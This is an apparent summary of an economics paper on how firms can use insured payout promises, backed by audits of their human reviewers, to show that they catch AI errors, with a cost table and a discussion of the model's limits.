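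*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyzes one way a practice whose reviewers catch most AI errors can prove that it is better. The practice promises to pay the client a fixed sum if an AI error gets through. This promise costs such a practice less, so a practice that has let its reviewers go may not be able to afford to make the same promise.

Bauer assumes, for illustration, that the AI fails on 25 percent of jobs and that a client can prove 60 percent of uncaught failures. Skilled reviewers catch about 84 percent of failures and unskilled ones about 17 percent. The table applies these numbers to a hypothetical firm with $100,000 of its own money to pledge and an insurer that can add $900,000. The insurer charges a premium equal to expected losses plus 25 percent.

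| Arrangement | Expected cost to skilled firm, per job | Expected cost to unskilled firm, per job | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pledges $100,000 alone | $2,400 | $12,400 | $10,000 |
| $1 million pledge, insurer doesn't check the firm | $85,800 | $95,800 | $10,000 |
| $1 million pledge, insurer fully audits the firm | $29,800 | $152,000 | $122,000 |

The promise costs an unskilled firm more than a skilled one, and this difference discourages unskilled firms from making it. An insurer that charges every firm the same premium adds nothing to the difference, however much money it puts up, and makes the promise much more expensive for the skilled firm. An insurer that audits staffing, training records and practice drills can charge the unskilled firm more, which increases the difference twelvefold. Good reviewers then visibly lower their employer's premium, which gives the employer a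 reason to keep them and keep them in practice.

Insurers may not want to do these audits. In Bauer's model, an insurer that charges every firm the same price profits from overcharging skilled firms, so it won't pay for an audit that would end this. Clients and skilled firms would gain from the audit, but somebody has to arrange for them to pay for it. Bauer suggests rules that would make insurers disclose how carefully they check, so that firms could buy a better audit. But if the results become fully public, clients can rely on them directly and don't need the firm's own promise.

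The approach also weakens as AI improves. As unskilled reviewers using AI come closer to matching skilled ones, certification is worth its cost only for increasingly large contracts. This problem is similar to incentive collapse, and insurance doesn't solve it.

Bauer describes two possible tests of the theory, one using insurers' new exclusions for generative AI and the other a survey of corporate buyers, but has run neither. Bauer also notes that no study shows how a reviewer's catch rate depends on how much they practice. When reviewers expect to be replaced, the audit also doesn't measure everything the client needs. A drill can show that they are able to catch the AI's errors when they know they are being tested, but whether they catch errors in routine work near the end of their contracts also depends on whether they still want to.
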